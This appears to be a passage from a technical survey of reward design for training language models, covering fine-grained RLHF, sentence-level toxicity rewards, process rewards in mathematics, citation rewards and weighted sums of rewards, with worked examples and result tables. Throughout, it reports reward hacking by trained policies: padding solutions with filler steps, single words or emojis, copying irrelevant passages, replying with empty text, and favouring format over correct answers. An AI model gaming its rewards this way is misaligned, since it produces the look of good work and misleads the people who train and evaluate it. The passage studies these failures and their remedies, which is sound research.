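Wu and colleagues did not calculate what their policy gains by adding a sentence, but the answer follows from their reward formula. Because a segment earns either +1 or −1, one with a chance p of passing earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. The expected gain from one more sentence is therefore

w₁ · Σᵢ (2pᵢ − 1) + w₂ · (2q − 1) + w₃ · ΔC − KL cost

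where

- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for relevance, factuality and completeness;
- pᵢ is the chance that sub-sentence i passes the relevance model;
- q is the chance that the sentence passes the factuality model;
- ΔC is the change in the answer's completeness score.

A sentence that the policy copies from the passages may be true but irrelevant. If it has two sub-sentences and the reward models score it correctly, it fails twice on relevance and passes once on factuality. With a relevance weight of 0.4, its total reward is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.3. The total rises to −0.1 at a weight of 0.3 and to +0.1 at 0.2.

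The same sum works for other kinds of sentence. These figures are for sentences with two sub-sentences, before completeness and the KL cost:

| Sentence | Relevance weight 0.4 | Relevance weight 0.3 | Relevance weight 0.2 | No relevance reward | No factuality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and on the point | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| False but on the point | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
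| True but off the point | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| False and off the point | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

A true, relevant sentence always gets the highest reward or ties for it. The settings differ in the two middle rows. When the relevance weight is above 0.25, a false but relevant sentence gets a higher reward than a true but irrelevant one, and below 0.25 the order reverses. Without the relevance reward, copying any true sentence gets a reward of 0.5, which explains why the policy kept going almost to the limit. Without the factuality reward, a false sentence gets the same reward as a true one.

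Because of the KL penalty, the policy responds gradually to these gains. For a single choice, such as whether to add a sentence, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the starting odds by e^(G/β), where G is the gain before the KL penalty. If the starting policy would add the true but irrelevant sentence half the time and β is 0.3, the best policy would add it 27% of the time at a relevance weight of 0.4, 42% at 0.3, 58% at 0.2 and 84% with no relevance reward. The observed lengths rise in the same order, from 75 tokens to 99, 110 and 179.

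The order only weakly supports the calculation, since almost any penalty on irrelevant text would produce it. The signs fit less well. At a relevance weight of 0.3 the gain is negative, so the policy should have written fewer such sentences than before training, but its answers to the development questions grew slightly, from 97 to 102 tokens.

Errors by the reward models could explain this. Suppose the relevance model flags an irrelevant sub-sentence 70% of the time, and the factuality model accepts a true sentence 80% of the time. These illustrative rates are close to the two models' overall accuracy. The gains for the true but irrelevant sentence become −0.02, +0.06 and +0.14. That would explain the slight growth at 0.3, but not why answers were so much shorter at 0.4. The policy's sentences presumably varied too much for one typical case to predict answer length.

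The completeness reward could also change the outcome, but only for sentences that add a lot. Chen and colleagues, who followed the recommended settings of the 2023 experiment, subtracted the average completeness score, divided by the standard deviation (8.3 on the reward model's own scale) and multiplied by 0.3. A sentence that raises an answer's completeness by a full standard deviation therefore adds 0.3 to the reward, while replacing a false sentence with a true one adds 1.0.

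Earlier research in simpler settings had found that the sign of a repeated reward determined how long an agent kept going. *DERAIL* (2020) describes a test, based on earlier work by Kostrikov and colleagues, in which an agent can either end an episode early or continue until time runs out. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in another, to reveal algorithms that are biased towards continuing or stopping. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received only positive rewards always ran to the time limit and never learned the task. Negative rewards led to shorter episodes, but in some environments the agents ended them without completing the task.

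### Why the stated weights mislead

A reward model's influence is better measured by its weight multiplied by its density, the number of rewards it gives per answer, than by its weight alone. The weights alone (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3) suggest that factuality mattered most. An answer has about 5.4 sub-sentences, or about 2.7 sentences at two sub-sentences each.

| Component | Weight | Rewards per answer | Weight × density |
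|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.3 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Factuality | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Relevance and completeness have the same weight, but relevance can change the return about five times as much. Completeness's contribution of 0.3 is a typical size, not a maximum, because a completeness score can exceed 1. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts its product from 2.2 to 1.1, from well above factuality's to below it. This is why such a small change had such a large effect.

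Punctuation also affects the reward, because commas and semicolons divide a sentence into sub-sentences that each receive a relevance score. A true but irrelevant sentence raises the total reward if the relevance weight is below 0.5 divided by the number of sub-sentences. That threshold is about 0.17 for a sentence with three sub-sentences and 0.5 for one without commas or semicolons, so a sentence of the second kind raises the reward at all three weights that Wu and colleagues compared. In the answer about the French, the words naming the two treaties contained no comma, so they lengthened the answer without adding another relevance score. Wu and colleagues do not report whether any policy learned to use fewer commas in irrelevant text.

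Weight times density still overstates the influence of a component whose scores hardly vary. If every answer the policy writes gets the same relevance score, the policy cannot learn from that score which answers to prefer. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for GRPO. When components vary independently, each one's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98.

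Wu and colleagues used PPO, which does not standardise each group's total in this way, but spread is still a useful check on the table above. If the verdicts within an answer were independent, good and bad ones would partly cancel out, and the standard deviations of the relevance and factuality totals would both be about 0.7, against 0.3 for completeness. If the verdicts tended to agree within an answer, the relevance total would have the largest spread. Factuality does not have the clear lead that its weight suggests in either case.

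Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easy Japanese, using the equally weighted sum of a translation quality score and a readability score as the reward. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it reworded the English sentence and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the trained model's translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%.

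Changing the weights does not always push a policy in the intended direction. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to steer the trade-offs between several qualities of process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. Reweighting failed completely with a Llama model and worked only partly with Qwen2.5 14B. Training favoured simpler output even when the weights should have favoured the opposite. The suggested explanation is that when one reward component dominates, it alone determines which outputs rank higher, so a policy whose outputs are already similar on that component gets little useful signal.

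Two other studies with fixed weights had similar results. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that favouring the harder goal helped only partly. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that reducing the weight of an easier goal could delay the point at which it dominated, but did not reliably prevent it from dominating.

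### Whether the rewards keep each other in check

On their project page, Wu and colleagues say that the three reward models "both complement and compete with each other", and that removing any one of them makes performance worse. Rouge scores, which played no part in the training, support this. They fell by almost six points when the relevance reward was removed, but by only about one point or less when either the factuality or the completeness reward was removed.

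The removal runs come close to showing that each reward model can be exploited alone, but each run kept two reward models. They also don't show that the reward models are safe in combination. When the relevance reward was removed, for example, copying took over, and both factuality and completeness rewarded it. The payoff calculation suggests that factuality alone would have been enough to cause the copying, but Wu and colleagues did not report a run with only one reward.

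The copying also did not depend on errors by the factuality model. Most of the copied sentences were true, and the model correctly passed them. A more accurate factuality model would have rewarded copying even more. A separate penalty for irrelevance stopped the copying, and this is the best argument in these results for using several narrow rewards together.

That protection covers only faults that at least one of the reward models detects. None of the three penalises copying as such or rewards explaining something in new words. The factuality model was more reliable on copied sentences than on rephrased ones, and the completeness model learned from labels based on word overlap. So even with all three rewards, the policy could score well by stitching together sentences from the passages, as it did in its answer about the French.

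The relevance and completeness weights were also chosen, from values between 0 and 0.5, using the same reward models that trained the policy. A policy that raised all three scores while its answers got worse would therefore have been rated a success.

Some outside evidence supports the chosen weights. The middle setting had the highest Rouge score of the three, though by only about one point. It also did well in the human evaluation, but the annotators did not evaluate the other two settings, so their judgements can't show that it was best. The right weights would probably change with the task, because a policy that writes longer sentences with more commas receives more relevance scores for each factuality score.

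The limit on how far the policy could move may also have helped. Chen and colleagues interrupted training whenever the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed a threshold, a safeguard against reward hacking that they say they took from Wu and colleagues. The runs therefore show the three rewards limiting one another fairly close to the starting policy, where the text was similar to the reward models' training data. Further away, the policy would have had more room to find answers that score well on all three reward models but don't satisfy a reader.

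## Paying a reward more often: toxicity by sentence, mathematics by step

The question-answering experiment changed both the reward's error types and its density, meaning how often the model receives a reward. Experiments with a single type of error can isolate the effect of density. Wu and colleagues ran one on toxic language in the same 2023 paper, and other researchers have since tried rewarding each step of a mathematical solution. Denser rewards helped in some of these experiments and made training fail in others, depending largely on whether the model could get more reward by writing more.

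### Toxicity, sentence by sentence

The policy was GPT-2 large, released by OpenAI in 2019. It continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from the web that often lead GPT-2 to write something offensive. Responses were limited to 48 tokens, so few were probably longer than three sentences.

The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that learned from millions of human judgements. It gives a text a score between 0 (not toxic) and 1 (toxic). In one version of the training, the policy received a single reward at the end of its response:

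1 − P(y)

where P(y) is the toxicity score of the whole response y. In the other version, the policy received a reward after every sentence:

R_j = P(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − P(y₁ … y_j)

where y₁ … y_j is the response up to and including sentence j. A sentence that makes the response more toxic therefore earns a negative reward, and one that leaves the score unchanged earns zero.

Suppose that empty text scores 0, and that the toxicity score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.62 after the third. The three rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and −0.02, so the policy can tell that the second sentence did most of the damage. Their sum is

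(0 − 0.05) + (0.05 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.62) = −0.62.

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores remain in the sum (a telescoping sum). The single reward for the same response is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, which is 1 higher than this sum. The difference is 1 for every response, so the two versions rank all responses in the same order.

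The policy gains nothing by padding its text under this scheme. If it adds a fourth sentence and the score stays at 0.62, the extra reward is zero. Harmless text might dilute an insult and lower the score, but that would raise the single reward by the same amount. If the reward were instead 1 minus each sentence's own toxicity, every harmless sentence would earn nearly 1, and the policy could raise its return by writing as many of them as possible.

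### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version of this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but these can change what the agent learns to do. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in loops instead, repeatedly collecting the shaping reward.

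Ng and colleagues showed that the best policy stays the same if the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 there is no discount). A cyclist who rides in a loop comes back to the same potential, so without a discount the loop earns nothing. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

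In the toxicity experiment, a state is the text so far, and its potential is minus its toxicity score. *Length Value Model* (2026), which suggests using a response's predicted remaining length as a potential, lists the conditions for the guarantee. The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the main reward, and the potential must not change during training. The toxicity potential meets the second condition because Perspective stayed fixed while the policy learned.

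A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it can't make a bad response worth more than a good one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit, which is too pessimistic for potential-based rewards.

If the goal is the same, the benefit of the sentence rewards must come from easier learning. With a perfect value model, PPO would make the same updates in both versions, because the value model's prediction would already drop at the end of the toxic sentence. But the value model was GPT-2 base, which is smaller than the policy and had to learn to make these predictions during training. The sentence rewards gave it that information directly.

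### What the sentence rewards achieved

Wu and colleagues generated four responses to each test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model, in this case GPT-2 XL. They also compared their policies with GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer a model's word choice as it generates text.

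| System | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The single reward cut toxicity by about a third, and the sentence rewards cut it by more than half, with hardly any loss of fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence rewards. The figures are averages over three runs.

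The two versions used different settings. The researchers searched the same range for both and chose settings that gave similar perplexity, with a KL penalty of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They found that a weaker penalty lowers toxicity but raises perplexity, so the weaker penalty probably explains part of the toxicity gap. It can't easily explain why the policy with sentence rewards also had lower perplexity. Lowering the single-reward policy's penalty to 0.1 would presumably have made its text less toxic but even less fluent.

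A more serious problem is that Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity results. The policy with sentence rewards may have become better at avoiding offensive text, or better at writing offensive text that Perspective misses. Its low perplexity makes gibberish unlikely, but a fluent insult in unusual words would go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues reported no human judgements of toxicity. Still, both policies were trained on Perspective's scores, so neither had that advantage over the other.

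### Mathematics: when the rewards add up

In mathematics, the segment is usually one step of a solution. A *process reward model* scores each step for correctness, and the policy typically receives these scores in addition to a reward for a correct final answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with PPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Leaving out the KL penalty, the return was

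r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + 5 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

where r_k is the process reward model's score for step k, between 0 and 1, and K is the number of steps.

To label the training data for the process reward model, a larger model continued each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This doesn't test whether the step was useful. A pointless remark easily counts as correct, because the larger model can still solve the problem after it.

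Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, so the third is probably wrong. The scores sum to 2.6. If the policy adds three filler steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 5.3, but the mistake remains. Correcting the third step would add at most 0.8. It might also earn the 5 points for a correct answer, but six filler steps would earn 5.4 and are much easier to write.

The policy learned to do this. Its solutions grew longer and contained more and more short steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. One problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to steps such as "nothing", which scored 0.13. Even a step that scored 0.13 earned more reward than stopping. The return was 146.42, which would take more than 140 steps even if every step had scored 1 and the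 final answer had been correct.

Accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions. Rewarding only correct final answers had raised accuracy to 30.6%.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to stop the sum from growing. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

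r′_k = min(r_k − η, 0).

With η at 0.8, the four steps in the example above receive rewards of 0, 0, −0.6 and −0.1. A filler step that scores 0.9 adds nothing to the return, and one that scores below 0.8 lowers it. The scoring rule in Li and colleagues' *FG-PRM* has the same property.

Under Clip, a policy can avoid deductions by writing fewer steps, much as agents given only negative rewards in simpler settings learned to end their episodes early. The reward for a correct answer discourages this, since a solution that skips necessary steps is less likely to earn it.

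The second method, *Delta*, rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one's:

- r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1} for every step up to the third from last;
- r′_{K−1} = r_{K−1} for the second from last;
- r′_K = 0 for the last, since the reward for a correct answer already covers it.

The four steps now earn 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 0.9. This sum also telescopes, but it leaves the first step's score instead of a constant. The policy can therefore still gain by making its first step look good, but it gains at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

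Delta also stops the process reward model's scores for later steps from affecting the credit for earlier ones. For any step except the last, the rewards from that step onwards add up to that step's own score. From the second step, for example, they add up to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A policy therefore can't increase the credit for a weak step by following it with filler.

The researchers tested Clip and Delta by padding correct solutions with nonsense or repeated steps. Both methods kept the returns of the padded solutions within bounds. Two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and adjusting the rewards for length, could still give some padded solutions a higher return than the original.

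These are the results of training on MATH. "Most probable" means the policy always picked the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus step scores, summed (first pass) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus step scores, standardised (second pass) | 29.7% | 27.1% |
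| Plus step scores, standardised (fifth pass) | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Standardising the scores, as DeepSeek had done in *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but adding the step scores then improved on training with correct answers alone by only a little, less than one percentage point when the policy chose the most probable tokens and slightly more than one when it sampled. Gao and colleagues also tested the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and it did better than training with correct answers alone in all but one comparison.

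### Counting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a different exploit. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual steps, and used it to train Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed the step scores, the policy learned to describe only how it would approach a problem, without solving it.

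The paper explains that planning steps tend to score well because they contain little that could be wrong. In one example, about rotating a complex number, the response began with three planning steps and continued with six solution steps, some of them incorrect. Summing the rewards made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely. After many such updates, only the planning remained.

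Training with summed scores collapsed by step 25, even when the researchers also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If w is the worst step, the return from step t onwards is

- min(r_t, …, r_n) if t is at or before w;
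- 0 if t comes after w.

In the four-step example, the mistake is in the third step. The first two steps led up to it, so all three receive 0.2 each, and the fourth receives 0 because it comes after the mistake. Researchers who use process reward models to choose between finished solutions often already rank them by their worst step, so the new rule makes training consistent with that practice.

To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers left the sum in place and changed the scores:

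r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

where T, which they set to 0.1, controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. The rescaled scores in the example add up to 0.205. With three filler steps they add up to 0.207, so padding is still worth something, but almost nothing.

The table below applies each rule to the same example, before and after padding.

| Rule | Four steps | With three filler steps |
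|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Averaging the step scores keeps the reward from growing without limit, but padding still raises the average whenever the filler scores better than the rest of the solution. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average when training its process reward model, as a precaution against reward hacking. The example suggests this protection is only partial.

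Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. The toxicity experiment suggests a narrower cause. PPO summed the rewards there too, but the policy had no incentive to add sentences. Summation becomes a problem when a typical extra segment earns a positive reward, as true but irrelevant sentences did in some of the question-answering runs.

The minimum rule has the opposite weakness. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest response is a very short one. With process rewards alone, training went well until about step 270, when the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, with no information about whether anything follows, so it gave these responses high scores. This happened in every experiment that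 relied only on the process reward model.

In another variant, the researchers compared each step with the average step score of other responses to the same problem. This put responses with many steps at a disadvantage, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as one step. A policy can therefore change how often it receives a reward, because its output determines where each step ends.

Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the empty responses. These are the average scores on the five benchmarks, with the minimum rule wherever process rewards were involved:

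| Starting model | Before training | Process rewards | Correct answers | Process rewards, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

(Cheng and colleagues give 49.3% for process rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores they list average 48.3%.)

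The combination came first for all three models, but nearly all of its five-point lead in the middle row comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. The clearer benefit was speed. With process rewards, the policy needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on another benchmark, MATH-500.

Even the combination was sensitive to weighting. When the researchers doubled the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, four steps after the first long and highly repetitive responses passed the answer check. They tried giving such responses no reward, but the policy learned kinds of repetition that their measure didn't detect.

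### Discounting later steps

A milder remedy is to keep the sum but make later steps count for less. *SmartThinker* (He, Liu and Ling, 2025) rewards the individual steps of correct solutions, with the aim of training models to reason more briefly. The paper notes that if each step's credit is the sum of all later rewards, a longer correct solution gets more credit simply because it has more steps.

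They therefore multiplied the reward m steps ahead by γ^m, with γ at 0.95. If every step earns 1, the total is about 8 for ten steps and about 18.5 for fifty, and it never exceeds 20. Longer solutions still earn more, but each extra step adds less than the one before. Without the discount, solutions became excessively long. Adding this credit rule to a 7-billion-parameter model's training shortened the average response from 3,861 to 3,452 tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged.

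### Credit for the work before a mistake

A wrong solution often starts well, and ordinary GRPO penalises its good steps along with the bad ones. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, had a second language model, the teacher, find the first mistake in each incorrect solution. They then gave the text before the mistake more credit than the text after it. The amounts, which GRPO uses as its training signal for each token, are:

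- A_cor − b in a correct solution;
- λA_cor − b before the first mistake in an incorrect solution;
- A_inc − b from the first mistake onwards.

Here A_cor and A_inc are the signals that ordinary GRPO would give to correct and incorrect solutions, b is an adjustment that makes the average zero, and λ sets how much credit the good part of a failed solution receives.

The experiment includes a good test of whether locating the error helps. In one condition, the same teacher judged each solution, but training applied its verdict to the whole text. Adding the location of the first mistake raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points across two student models and three teachers. In programming, the gain ranged from zero to 1.2 points. The teacher supplied more information when it located a mistake, so the gains aren't purely due to rewarding more often, but they also didn't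 come just from adding a second model as a judge.

The results also show how easily such credit turns into a reward for length. These are the figures for one student model, Qwen3-4B, in mathematics:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

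At λ = 1, the good part of a failed solution receives as much credit per token as a correct solution. A policy that can't solve a problem then benefits from writing more correct but unhelpful text before it goes wrong. Han and colleagues calculate that this incentive disappears only if λA_cor is no greater than b, which was typically about 0.05. When half the solutions are correct, A_cor is 1, so λ could be at most about 0.05, and they set it to 0.

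As another safeguard, the researchers treated solutions that ran into the length limit as wrong from the first token. Otherwise, an unfinished solution that contained no mistakes could have counted as good work throughout.

### Sentence scores learned from ordinary preferences

All of these methods need something that can judge part of a response, such as a toxicity detector or a process reward model. Two papers from 2025 instead describe methods that learn scores for parts of a response from preferences between whole responses. These scores allow more frequent rewards, but they don't distinguish between types of error.

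*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) divides a response at points where the starting model was uncertain about the next token. A reward model scores each segment and is trained so that the average score across a response predicts which response people preferred. Before using the scores in PPO, the method subtracts the typical score for a segment at that point in a response and divides by the standard deviation. An extra segment of typical quality then adds about zero reward, which removes much of the incentive to pad, although filler that scores above average would still increase the total reward.

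*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores each sentence by how much the reward model's output changes from the beginning of the sentence to its end. It combines these scores using learned weights, so some sentences can matter more than others. If all the weights were equal, the sum would telescope, as in the toxicity experiment, leaving an ordinary reward model for whole responses.

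This model beat a whole-response reward model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two responses. But RewardBench uses fixed pairs of responses, so this result doesn't show whether a policy trained on the sentence scores would learn to pad its responses.

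## When one component is easier to satisfy: citations and answer format

When a reward has several components, a policy can raise its return by concentrating on the easiest one. Adding a citation or following a required format is easier than answering a hard question correctly. Training may then neglect the harder component, depending on how often one response can satisfy both and how the algorithm turns the summed reward into an update.

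### Three rewards for answers with citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite those passages by number. The model rarely produced citations on its own, so it first imitated cited answers that ChatGPT had written. Training then used three rewards:

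- **Correctness.** Each question comes with a list of facts that a complete answer contains. The policy earns +0.2 for every listed fact in its answer and −0.2 for every missing one, and receives the total at the end of the response.
- **Citation recall.** A sentence earns +0.2 if the passages it cites, taken together, support it, and −0.2 if they don't. The policy receives this at the end of the sentence.
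- **Citation precision.** A citation earns +0.2 if it helps to support its sentence and −0.2 if it doesn't. The policy receives this at the citation's closing bracket.

A citation counts as helping if it meets two conditions. All the passages cited for the sentence must together support it, and the passage in question must either support the sentence alone or be needed for the others to support it. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, makes these judgements.

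Suppose a question has three listed facts, and the policy's two-sentence answer contains two of them. The first sentence cites passage 2, which supports it. The second cites passage 4, which supports it, and passage 1, which is irrelevant.

| Token that receives the reward | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| closing bracket of [2] | | | +0.2 |
| end of the first sentence | | +0.2 | |
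| closing bracket of [1] | | | −0.2 |
| closing bracket of [4] | | | +0.2 |
| end of the second sentence | | +0.2 | |
| end of the response | +0.2 | | |

The return is 0.8. Supplying the missing fact would add 0.4, since −0.2 would become +0.2. But an extra sentence with one good citation would also add 0.4, even if it had nothing to do with the question. Citing a second passage that also supports the sentence by itself would add another 0.2.

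These rewards therefore favour long, heavily cited answers, much as the 2023 question-answering rewards favoured copying once the relevance reward was removed. Yet the policy did not start padding its answers. On 2,169 questions from a dataset it had not trained on, it wrote 7,293 sentences before reinforcement learning and 7,322 after. A KL penalty of 0.3 may have kept the policy too close to its starting point to learn to exploit the rewards.

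A later citation reward, in *DR Tulu* (2025), scores each claim for recall and precision but averages the results, so extra cited claims don't automatically add reward. A separate component measures the share of cited passage numbers that exist, which a policy can satisfy without understanding the passages.

### Paying for each segment or once at the end

Huang and colleagues compared their method with a "holistic" reward, which was the same sum of three rewards given once, at the end of the response. In the 2023 experiment, the holistic reward came from a separate model trained on overall preferences. The citation experiment therefore tests the effect of when the policy receives the rewards, not whether splitting them by error type helps.

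The researchers ran the comparison using both PPO and rejection sampling, in which a model generates several answers and learns to imitate the best-scoring one. For the holistic version of rejection sampling, they generated 16 complete answers and kept the best. For the other version, they started each step with eight partial answers, generated two possible next sentences for each, and kept the best eight of the resulting 16.

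They trained on three datasets together. The table covers two of them, ASQA (the ambiguous questions from the 2023 experiment) and ELI5 (mostly "why" and "how" questions).

| Training | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT only | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
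| PPO, one payment | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| PPO, payment per segment | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, whole answers | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 11.6 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Rejection sampling, sentence by sentence | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |

With PPO, giving a reward for each segment raised scores by at most about two points, and citation recall on ELI5 was slightly lower. When the researchers trained a separate model on each dataset, the advantage on ASQA shrank to less than one point on every measure.

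The gap was wider with rejection sampling, but that is weaker evidence for frequent rewards. Choosing after every sentence is a better search method because it discards a bad sentence before the model builds on it, which gives the model better answers to imitate. Rejection sampling also used the same entailment model as the final evaluation, while PPO used a smaller one to save time. Some of the larger gain could come from selecting answers that the evaluation model mistakenly scores too highly.

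Better citations did not make the answers much more factual. The best model combined both training methods. On the unfamiliar dataset, its citations supported 66.1% of its sentences, up from 51.3% before either method. Factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports, rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%.

Huang and colleagues also read 30 of this model's answers and found 19 citation errors, 12 of which were misreadings of a cited passage (counts calculated from their percentages). In one misreading, the model listed "Kiske", the title of an album by the singer Michael Kiske, as a band he belonged to.

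### How different answers get the same sum

On ELI5, every version of the training raised the citation scores and slightly lowered correctness. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues found much larger losses of this kind and traced them to the weighted sum.

Yuan and colleagues first studied mathematics, with three rewards between 0 and 1: one for a correct final answer, one for the required format and one for staying within a length limit. Under equal weights, a correct answer that breaks the format and runs too long earns a total of 1, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies only the format. The policy's update depends on the total, so it doesn't reflect which component earned the reward. They call this *profile aliasing*.

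A wrong answer can also outscore the correct but untidy one, instead of tying with it, because it earns 2 if it is short and correctly formatted.

Training then tends to improve the easy components first. A policy can learn a format quickly because almost every response shows whether a change helped. Correct answers become rare as the policy produces more short, tidy, wrong ones, and a GRPO group with no correct answer provides no information about how to be correct. The researchers call this *shortcut lock-in*.

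In one training run of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems, the accuracy, format and length rewards had equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

Each group contained eight responses. If all problems had been equally hard, the share of groups with no correct answer would have risen from 9% to 47% in those five steps.

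These are the average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |

On AIME, the hardest of the three, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

The choice of rewards probably made this worse. The length reward began to fall at 2,800 tokens and reached zero at 3,000, the generation limit. A response that hit the limit lost its length reward, and usually its format reward too, because it had not reached the closing tag. Finishing in time therefore counted almost twice, and after training the length and format scores were nearly identical.

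The training succeeded in raising the reward, the average of the three scores, from 46.0 to 75.4. This counts as reward hacking only because the designers cared more about accuracy than about format, even though they weighted the scores equally.

Equal weights did not always reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started much weaker, improved from 8.5% to 15.9%. Yuan and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

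*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same risk for models that use tools. Its reward combined points for correctness with points for behaviour, such as avoiding redundant steps, and the behavioural points are often easier to earn.

### When citations replace answers

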